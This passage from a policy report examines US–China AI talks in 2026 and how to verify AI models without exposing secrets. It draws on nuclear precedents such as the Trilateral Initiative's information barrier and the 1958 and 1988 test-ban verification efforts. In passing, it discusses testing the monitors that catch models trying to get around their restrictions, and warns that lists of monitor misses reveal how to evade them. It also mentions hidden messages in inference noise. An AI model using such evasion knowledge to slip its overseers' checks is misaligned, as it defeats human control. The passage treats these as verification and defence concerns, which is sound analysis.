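Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. At the White House, Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line.

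The White House published its list of outcomes late that night, and China's State Council followed the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely. In the American text, the countries have "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue, with the next exchange due "by November 2026". In the Chinese text, they agree on the establishment of an AI Dialogue, with the next exchange due "in November 2026". Both promise a channel for incidents. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which the Chinese text does not use.

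Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Bessent did not answer either question in his speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the governments had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

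Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and reached the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced the next day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes more general remarks from Xinhua's account, in which Xi calls on the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control.

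Only one round of the dialogue is confirmed, in New York. The Chinese-language udn news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, published two days after the Shenzhen meeting, gave 27 November as the date of the second round. Officials had already met several times, online and in person, to settle the agenda and attendees. It is unclear whether the second round took place as planned, and there is no public sign that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

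### Matching the agenda to the risks

Bessent named three subjects in November: testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in command, and incident alerts. The AI passages of the two September texts do not mention testing, so the evidence for that subject is Bessent's account of what the Americans expected.

Bessent spoke of exchanging "best practices" for testing. In the scheme of Bucknall and colleagues, this falls under protocols, the safest area, rather than evaluations. Officials could explain how long testing lasts, who does it and which findings would stop a release without showing any test questions. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the dialogue next take up a similar subject, the duties developers must meet before releasing a system.

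Officials could start from existing commitments. Bucknall and colleagues mention that many leading developers promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and that 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments drawn up by a think tank under China's industry ministry. The two governments could compare these documents line by line without revealing any secrets, but they would learn only what companies have promised. To learn whether companies keep their promises, each government would need results from the other's tests, and sharing those would reveal more.

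Human command is a better subject for shared evaluation than it may seem, because governments can test the systems that supervise AI instead of the AI itself. Developers use monitoring software to detect when a model produces dangerous material or tries to get around its restrictions. Bucknall and colleagues judge that cooperating to test these monitors does not carry the same risks as cooperating to test models. The parties would still have to handle the results carefully, because a list of what a monitor misses shows how to evade it.

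Military command is a less promising area for joint testing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. Liao also said there were too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. The two sides could write such scenarios together using imagination and some military knowledge, without access to anyone's weapons, but officers might hesitate to discuss realistic cases that revealed how they expected to fight.

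Incident alerts lack an agreed definition of an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that countries settle on one, then specify which types and sizes of incident they must report, what information they must share and with whom. Writing these rules is also protocol work, so it carries little risk. Without them, each government will be tempted to decide that its own incidents are too small to report.

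The dangers that both governments fear most are harder to test together because the testing exposes a lot of expert knowledge. Of these dangers, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is particularly concerned that one government might mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack by the other, and that small groups might use AI to make biological weapons that once required a state laboratory.

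In biology, the governments could share how they run a test while keeping the questions secret. Each would then know that the other was testing for the same danger, though not how well. In cyber testing, either side could also use the results against the other. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent has already accused "dangerous" Chinese models of playing a part in cyberattacks and argued that an American lead is the best defence against them. A joint finding that a Chinese model helped hackers would strengthen that argument, so China has little reason to help produce one. Alerts are a better starting point for cyber because they directly address the fear of misunderstanding without requiring either side to test the other's models.

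### Chips and copying

Bessent's list did not include chip controls. The United States restricts the sale of its most advanced AI chips, and the best one Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits by renting computing power in overseas data centres. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent's department was therefore tightening the chip controls while he led the American side of the AI dialogue.

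China has linked cooperation on AI to American trade restrictions. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) reports that on a 6 November call with Bessent and Greer, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" over recent restrictions. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), supports the dialogue but accuses Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while limiting high-tech exports to China.

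Leaving chips out makes the dialogue easier to start, since talks on testing might never begin if they had to wait for a chip deal. But any new chip restriction could still disrupt the dialogue, and the November rule was an early test of that risk. Xi met Trump three days after the rule, and two days later udn was still reporting a date for the next AI round. China has so far protested without walking out, though it had little to lose by staying.

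Chinese companies are accused of copying American models by distillation. Beijing rejects the accusation, but the dispute is harder to keep out of the talks. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda, but the AI passages of the resulting texts did not mention it. The dispute limits what the two sides can test, because questioning a rival's model at length is also a way to distill it. If the US government believes the accusation, it may describe its tests to China but is unlikely to let Chinese testers question an unreleased American model.

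### Who wants the talks, and why

The Brookings proposal starts with a narrow technical exchange and leaves "red lines" (firm limits on what AI may do) until later. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren also favour a narrow scope, with regular meetings. They model the dialogue on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss encounters at sea and in the air.

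That forum met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Officers chose topics for 2027 and reviewed how the two sides had applied their rules for encounters over the year, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI dialogue cannot hold a similar review yet because it has no rules.

The maritime forum is an imperfect precedent. China cancelled its meetings in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Ships and aircraft are also visible to both sides, so each has its own record of an encounter. When an AI system does something dangerous inside a company, the other country may never find out unless somebody reports it.

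Even a limited exchange could provide useful intelligence. An American official who hears which failures Chinese testers look for learns something about what Chinese models can do, and perhaps which ministry has the power to stop a release. Chinese officials would learn the same about the United States. Whether this favours one side depends on how much each already knows. Because American companies publish a good deal about their testing, the United States may learn more than it reveals.

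Sceptics in Washington can argue that Beijing will use the talks to seek relief from chip controls, or to look responsible while it catches up. There is fairly good evidence that it will seek relief, since China Daily openly linked the talks to the controls. But raising a grievance in a negotiation is ordinary bargaining, and shows little about whether China would keep an agreement on testing. The claim about looking responsible is difficult to judge while the talks demand so little.

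Chinese commentators are suspicious too. According to Asia Times, they believed the Trump administration wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls regardless of the talks, which it did with the November rule. The agenda can look American to Beijing because it covers the risks Bessent listed and omits the restrictions China complains about most. Given this mutual distrust, Xiao recommends accepting that competition will continue and pursuing practical cooperation alongside it.

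### What the talks require so far

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish *coordination*, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue the same goals separately, from *collaboration*, in which they work on a goal together. They cite a joint test of an AI model by the American and British safety institutes as an example of collaboration. The Lima statement and the Shenzhen understanding are examples of coordination. The September agreement adds a commitment to keep talking and set up a channel.

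None of this obliges either government to test a model, show the other a result or delay a release. Trump's remarks suggest that a stricter promise is unlikely soon. According to Mint, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations, but VOA quotes a declaration from the same week that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

The incident channel is the closest the agreement comes to imposing a duty. But until the two governments define an incident, neither can break the agreement by staying silent. The last chapter's calculations about cheating hardly apply yet, because the agreement contains almost no obligations to violate.

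## Giving access without giving up secrets

A tester must see enough to believe the result. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, anything else it sees can prevent an agreement that both sides want. American and Soviet scientists faced this problem in 1988, because a cable close enough to a bomb to measure the explosion can also pick up clues to the bomb's design.

The tester has secrets to protect too, namely the test questions. A developer that knows them can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then partly measures memory. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. A tester who sends questions through a company's ordinary API reveals them to the company and has only a promise that they won't be stored.

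The company could instead hand over the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, but few companies would agree to that. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that governments and companies increasingly treat the theft of weights as a threat to national security.

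### Measuring plutonium through a barrier

Nuclear inspectors worked on a similar problem from 1996 to 2002. The United States and Russia considered placing plutonium left over from their weapons programmes under permanent monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Some of it was still in classified forms, such as warhead components, and the agency's usual instruments would have revealed secret information about them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers to help other states build weapons, so neither government could simply let international inspectors examine these items.

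*The Trilateral Initiative* describes the three parties' project of that name and was written by Shea, the former head of the IAEA office responsible for it. The negotiators considered accepting only unclassified material, which would have been easy. They also considered confirming that each item was a real warhead or warhead part, which would have required a secret template for comparison. They settled on accepting classified items without trying to prove that they came from warheads. A state could therefore have submitted any suitable weapons plutonium, but that plutonium would still have been out of military use.

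The working group looked for an instrument that could not collect secrets and found none. It turned to sensitive instruments behind an information barrier. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list the three properties that the equipment had to confirm:

- the container holds plutonium;
- it has less than 0.1 grams of plutonium-240 for each gram of plutonium-239, as weapons plutonium does;
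- the mass of plutonium exceeds an agreed threshold.

The parties had not fixed the mass threshold by 2001 and expected to set it separately for each stock.

The sealed container sits inside a shielded chamber. One detector records the energies of its gamma rays, which identify plutonium and give the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. Another counts neutrons that arrive in groups. Plutonium-240 emits these when its atoms split spontaneously, so the count gives an estimate of its mass. A computer combines the two results to calculate the total mass of plutonium. If there are 60 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06, there are 60/0.06 = 1,000 grams of plutonium-239, and about 1,060 grams altogether. The computer compares the ratio and total with the agreed limits and displays only yes or no.

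The real mass and ratio are secret, so the design keeps them for as short a time as possible. The computers have no hard drives and hold classified data only in memory that goes blank without power. Their software is stored on read-only chips. Shielding blocks stray signals, and the few data lines carry information in only one direction. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a "security watchdog" circuit cuts the power.

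### Trusting a machine the other side has handled

A host might worry that the inspectors had hidden a recorder in the equipment, and the inspectors might worry that the host had rigged the equipment to show "yes" every time. Inspectors normally check an instrument on a sample they have measured independently. But here the best samples were the classified items themselves, and the unclassified plutonium available for testing might be quite unlike them.

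Langner and colleagues describe two modes that partly address whether inspectors can trust the equipment. In open mode, inspectors measure unclassified material and can see all the raw data. In secure mode, they see only a yes-or-no result. The security circuits send nothing but power to the measuring equipment, so it receives no signal indicating which mode it is in. If it works correctly in open mode, inspectors therefore have good reason to trust it in secure mode. But a machine rigged to respond to some feature of the real containers would still pass every test on the unclassified samples.

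American laboratories built two prototypes. They demonstrated one at Los Alamos in June 1999 and the other a year later, outside the initiative, to a group that included many of the same American and Russian experts. Both developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers had no diagnostic information, and tracing them took a long time. Langner and colleagues suggested giving only the host access to error codes, through a one-way link to prevent tampering. They also wanted an electronic simulator that imitates a detector's output, so that inspectors could test the system without relying on the host's samples. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* describes a later talk in which Shea still listed instrument authentication among the unresolved issues.

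### Why nobody used it

The measurement was meant to be the first step in a longer process. Inspectors would seal the container and follow it to a conversion plant, where the host would turn the plutonium into an unclassified form out of their sight. The inspectors would check everything that entered or left the plant, and visit once a year to make sure warhead parts were not accumulating inside.

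The negotiators held 98 trilateral events in six years, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an abstract from an IAEA symposium. By November 2001 the two governments were close to a model agreement and had largely settled arrangements for storage sites at Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States. Shea blames politics for the initiative's end. A separate American–Russian deal on plutonium disposal had drawn attention away in 2000. The new Bush administration then rejected a disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and Putin's government was less supportive than Yeltsin's had been. In 2002 the parties declared the work a success and closed it, leaving each state to sign its own agreement with the agency, which neither did.

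The final report stated that the working group had found no technical obstacle to inspections. That seems generous, since authenticating the equipment remained a problem, and Shea himself writes that significant practical issues were left. But technology was probably not the main obstacle, since scientists demonstrated a prototype of the full system in 2009 and it did not lead to inspections. An information barrier makes access less risky for a government but doesn't give it a reason to want the inspection.

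### Counting what an answer gives away

Information theory puts a ceiling on how much a result can disclose. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one *bit*, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. If the chance of a yes is p, the average information in the answer is

H = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p).

This is one bit at p = 0.5, but only 0.08 bits if both sides are already 99 percent sure that a container will pass.

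AI tests usually return much more than a single verdict. Suppose a tester gives a model 5,000 prompts and marks each response safe or unsafe. The total score can take 5,001 values, so reporting only that number reveals at most log₂ 5,001, or about 12.3 bits. Reporting the result for every prompt reveals up to 5,000 bits. If the tester also keeps the responses, the limit rises to about 42 million bits, assuming each response is 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long and the model chooses each token from 130,000 possibilities. These are upper limits, but they explain why a company might accept a single verdict from a rival but refuse to let it keep a transcript.

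Repeated questions can reveal a secret even when each one is narrow. If inspectors could change the mass threshold, they could ask whether a container held more than 4 kilograms, then more than 2 or 6 depending on the answer, halving the range each time. Ten answers would narrow a mass between 0 and 8 kilograms to within 8 grams. The barrier therefore protects very little unless the threshold stays fixed for each item.

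Checking a large stock need not reveal much about it. Shea's working group treated the diversion of about 1 percent of the monitored plutonium as enough to signal a strategic change. If 1 percent of the containers in a large stock were dummies, inspectors who measured 299 containers at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. If each measurement gave only a yes-or-no answer, they would learn at most 299 bits about the stock.

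An answer can matter a great deal even if it contains only one bit of information. Whether a model gives working instructions for making a pathogen is a yes-or-no question, but a government might try hard to keep the answer from a rival.

### Putting a model and a test in the same sealed machine

The closest AI equivalent of the information barrier is a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses the key to sign a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The parties then compare this fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to.

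Trask and colleagues describe how two organisations can use an enclave to test a model without showing each other their secrets. The developer and tester exchange mock versions of the model and questions, so that each can write code that works with the other's. Each then submits its real material. They review each other's code, but either can black out sensitive parts of its own if the enclave restricts those parts to approved operations that cannot send data outside. The test runs only when both sides approve it. The enclave then releases the results to whoever the parties have chosen and shuts down.

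OpenMined, a non-profit that makes the software, tried an early version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute. In place of real secrets, the pilot used GPT-2 (a small, old public model) and five rows from a public set of biology questions. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

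In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test in which both the developer and the testers had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, tested it with unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, covering dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither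 the prompts nor the responses.

The test ran on one Nvidia H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Trask and colleagues do not state the model's size, but at one byte per parameter, about 80 billion parameters would fill that memory. They report that encryption takes under 5 percent of computing time, a figure from Nvidia's own earlier work. They publish no scores, so the pilot is evidence that the procedure runs but provides little evidence of how safe the model is.

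Google and AVERI's arrangement is also weaker evidence that this approach would work between rivals. Google owned the model and the cloud that hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and checked the enclave's fingerprint. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, because rewriting it with only open-source components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits, but a hostile government probably would not.

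Moving the test to a neutral cloud would solve only some of these problems. An enclave protects its users if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not conspire against them. The chips in the pilot came from Nvidia and Intel, so a Chinese laboratory using the same equipment would have to trust that neither American company was secretly helping the US government.

An enclave also does not hide the model's behaviour from the tester. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses. A rival in the same position could keep them and use them for distillation. The parties could prevent this by agreeing to grade the responses inside the enclave and release only a score, but automatic grading makes mistakes, and nobody could then reread a disputed response.

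### Proving which model answered

A company could submit a cautious model for testing and sell a different one. Cryptographic proofs offer a way to catch this. The company publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that fixes the tested model's weights without revealing them, and later attaches to each response a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

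Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference, on 2 November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a public Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 handled about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads can check it in about 17 seconds. Preparing the commitment takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Generating the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally, so a company could prove a sample of its responses but probably not all of them.

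Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists limits that Anthropic acknowledged. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, far fewer than many real conversations use. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

Another system, Sable, can handle longer texts but hides less. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one processor. Each proof reveals a little about the computation, and about 20,000 of them would expose the weights of a closed model. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for models whose weights are already public.

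Both systems work on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary AI calculations can give slightly different results on different runs. Solberg found that the whole-number version's top-ranked next token matched the original's 86.3 percent of the time. A proof about the whole-number version does not cover the original, so the company would have to test and sell the whole-number version.

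Rerunning a computation takes less computing power than producing a proof that it was done correctly. An inspector picks some of the operator's past work, runs it again and compares the outputs. Small numerical differences have been a weakness of this method, because a cheating operator can dismiss a mismatch as noise or hide a message in the noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) describes a way to reproduce outputs exactly, so that the check becomes pass or fail. The inspector must still rerun the model somewhere that both sides trust with the weights.

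### What is ready

Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed the wider set of methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and found that most needed years of research. Inspectors could, however, immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart expected basic secure testing in enclaves soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They thought engineers could design and test one tamper-resistant device for monitoring AI chips in less than two years and then fit it to existing hardware.

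Baker and colleagues describe the gaps in more detail in their 2025 survey. No one can reliably scan a finished chip to show that it matches its published design, which matters when one side's companies make the chips. Devices that intercept traffic between chips need software that can tell whether a data centre ran only the work it declared. Rerunning work to check it requires small computing clusters that both sides can guard, and tests that detect data crafted to fool the check.

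Together the surveys show that the methods states could use soonest, such as inspections and staff interviews, expose the most secrets, while the methods designed to protect secrets are mostly unfinished. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. But governments must be willing to grant that access, and the Trilateral Initiative began because two governments were unwilling to do so.

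Some of the missing work has started. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system for rerunning AI work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has set up equipment for a government-funded team to attack, with the results published even when a method fails. To participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on AI verification, proving which version of a model is running seemed feasible with current methods.

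### Does more assurance expose more?

Better technology may not resolve the conflict between access and secrecy. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, published in the online magazine War on the Rocks, that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. He considers an American–Chinese agreement to declare all training runs above a certain size. Inspectors would need information about chips, networks and workloads to check it, and that information would also show how fast a country could expand its computing power and where its bottlenecks were.

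A government that fears inspections will be used for spying will restrict the data it provides, leaving more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI accelerates the cycle because the software that helps inspectors find a hidden training run also helps them extract secrets from routine data. Inspectors can also store the data and analyse it years later with better systems.

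People building the technology reply that inspectors need not see most of this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes that the parties agree on a few narrow claims, such as "this compute is only being used for inference and not training" (inference means running a finished model). They would check those claims without sharing weights, training data or test questions. If a claim still exposed too much, they could narrow it further. Amodo sells engineering for such systems, so it has an interest in their success, but the Trilateral Initiative's three yes-or-no properties show that experts from rival states can agree on claims this narrow.

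Daley's objection still applies in part. He warns that even a series of summary reports may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. If a data centre confirmed every hour whether it was training a model, its 8,760 answers a year would be enough to reconstruct much of its schedule. A single annual statement that no run exceeded the limit would disclose at most one bit, but it might arrive months after a dangerous model was finished. Narrowing the claim therefore works better for a one-off test than for continuous monitoring, where the other side needs warning in time to respond.

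Daley wants designers to measure how much each system leaks, including when questions are repeated or answers are combined with other data, and to let the inspected party audit what inspectors collected and kept. He cites work that reduced disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but thinks it is still unproven that a whole arrangement could do this against a hostile state. He therefore recommends that governments, companies and independent scientists begin testing candidate systems together, in short cycles, before anyone takes a position on a treaty.

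## Running a joint test: nuclear explosions, 1958 and 1988

American and Soviet scientists twice worked out together how well one side could measure the other's nuclear explosions, which is close to what Daley recommends. In the summer of 1958 they met in Geneva and agreed on a worldwide detection system, which their governments never built. In 1988 they jointly measured one explosion in each country, and a treaty signed in 1974 later came into force.

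### Geneva, 1958

By 1958 public alarm about radioactive fallout had pushed the American and Soviet governments towards a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had long wanted to stop testing first and arrange monitoring later, because it thought foreign monitors might be spies, while the United States wanted monitoring in place first. President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts meet, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed after objecting that a ban was a political matter.

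*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes a misunderstanding that began with the invitation. The Soviets expected the experts to work out the details of a treaty that was certain to follow, while the Americans expected them to find out whether a treaty was possible. The American delegates were scientists, accompanied by three fairly junior State Department observers. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. The 2024 AI talks, also held in Geneva, had a similar mismatch.

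The experts had little trouble with detecting explosions in the air or the sea, which give off sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion can trap its debris, leaving only seismic waves to detect, and earthquakes produce those too. The experts had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT).

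The experts accepted only one way to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward in every direction, so the ground should first move upward at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the ground should first move downward at some stations. The Western experts wanted at least five stations to record a clear first movement from each event.

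The two sides' networks differed greatly in size. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 control posts and also wanted to use existing earthquake stations. The Western experts objected that a country could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires at its own stations. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships, designed for events of five kilotons and above.

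The conference adopted Penney's plan, which would still leave 20 to 100 events a year of five kilotons or more that nobody could identify without visiting the site. The experts accepted inspections in principle but did not settle who could order one. The West wanted every suspicious event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviets wanted each case decided by a commission in which every member had a veto.

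The CIA's Herbert Scoville describes the bargaining from the inside in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. When the Soviets presented theoretical figures for how far away microphones could pick up an explosion, three Western scientists worked overnight on data from more than 200 observations and showed that the real distances were much shorter. The Soviets accepted the Western text almost unchanged. They also gave way and accepted sampling flights over their territory and 15 to 20 foreign-staffed posts inside the Soviet Union, each with 30 or more people. Scoville concluded that they were not trying to design a system they could evade, because they had pressed for a more sensitive one than the West wanted.

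### New data from Nevada

The agreed figures lasted less than five months. In October 1958 the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series, which included underground explosions larger than Rainier. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the Geneva system would reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, rather than the agreed five.

The seismic waves from underground explosions were weaker than the experts had assumed. An explosion of a given size therefore resembled a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans now thought they had to rule out 10 to 15 times as many earthquakes. They also found the direction of the first movement harder to read.

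The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* shows that American scientists quickly proposed remedies. Each post could have about 100 seismometers instead of ten, and unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart could fill the gaps between posts. But these remedies meant asking Moscow to accept far more equipment on its territory than it had agreed to in August.

The Soviets refused to consider the new data because the Americans had not used the seismometers the conference had specified. The Americans replied that their instruments had performed better in a separate study. The Soviet objection was largely a pretext, but the experts had made it possible by specifying the equipment without agreeing how new evidence could change their conclusions.

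Soviet scientists also raised the more serious objection that the Americans had included readings from the "shadow zone" in their averages. Seismic waves are weak in this zone, between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from their source, so including the readings made the explosions look smaller.

Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, an American research institute, then argued that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large underground cavity. He thought this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, while the Panel on Seismic Improvement estimated a factor of about ten. The Soviets asked why a government that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to cheat on it. The question was politically fair, but test designers have to consider how a party could defeat the test, and the conference had not discussed deliberate evasion.

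Much of the American pessimism proved wrong. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew that the number was close to zero. Richards and Zavales judge that the Geneva network, had it been built, would have performed about ten times better than the United States was demanding in 1963.

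### A moratorium without inspectors

The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower proposed starting negotiations on 31 October and pausing tests for one year. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all rushed through tests before the deadline. The Soviet Union carried out two more in the first days of November and then stopped. In 1959 the United States and Britain extended the pause to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union promised not to resume testing until another country did, as Time reported. When the extension expired, the United States considered itself free to test but did not.

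No international body checked whether the three countries were keeping the moratorium. Each relied on its own instruments, which detected explosions in the atmosphere well but were much less reliable for small ones underground.

In early 1960 negotiators on both sides accepted the idea of banning all tests except underground ones below seismic magnitude 4.75, which the Americans believed was equivalent to about 20 kilotons. They still disagreed about inspections. The United States wanted about twenty a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets later offered three.

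On 28 August 1961 the American negotiator offered to drop the magnitude limit, and so ban all tests, in return for more control posts or inspections. Three days later the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, blaming French tests and the crisis over Berlin, and on 1 September it exploded a bomb in the atmosphere. The series was so large that Soviet scientists must have been preparing it for some time. On 30 October it included the largest explosion ever set off, which American scientists put at 58 megatons. The American weapons laboratories had not been allowed to buy even cable during the moratorium, in case it looked like preparation for testing, but they managed a small underground test on 15 September.

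American intelligence agencies had followed the change in Soviet incentives. During the moratorium, the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate* judged that the Soviets would find more tests desirable but had no overriding need for them. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7*, written a week after the Soviets resumed testing, concluded that military and technical needs had become a major and growing reason to resume. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the payoff from cheating had risen while the punishment had stayed the same. Burr and Montford (2003) describe pressure in Washington too, on both Eisenhower and Kennedy, to end the moratorium so that the laboratories could develop small battlefield weapons.

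Scoville had predicted in 1958 that the Soviet Union would openly abandon a moratorium rather than risk being caught cheating, and it did. But even a perfect detection system would have missed its preparations for new tests, because they involved no explosion. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe later concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research for the new series during the moratorium. In 1962 the United States proposed that heads of state regularly declare that they were not preparing tests, and that each side be allowed to inspect the other's declared test sites. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which also included other inspections.

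*Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, classes the moratorium as a partial success that then failed. That seems right, since the three governments carried out almost no nuclear tests for nearly three years without agreed verification. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, which gave seismologists the data the Geneva experts had lacked.

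### The 150-kiloton dispute

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests of nuclear weapons with a yield (explosive energy) above 150 kilotons, more than ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit took effect in 1976. Neither country had ratified the treaty by then, but both said they would respect it.

The treaty's protocol required each side to give the other geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The US Senate would not ratify the treaty, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, so it never received the data that might have reduced that doubt. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, also notes that the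 protocol gave neither side a way to check the other's declared yields.

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. The charge rested mainly on the size of the seismic waves. A seismologist measures how far the ground moves when the first wave arrives, corrects for distance and takes a logarithm to get a magnitude, m. One extra unit of magnitude means ten times as much movement. The yield Y, in kilotons, then follows from

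m = a + b·log₁₀(Y).

Seismologists find the constants a and b from explosions of known yield. The constants the US government used were secret, so the Office of Technology Assessment gave only the form of the equation. Richards and Zavales quote published figures for typical explosions at each country's main test site:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81·log₁₀(Y)
- Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75·log₁₀(Y)

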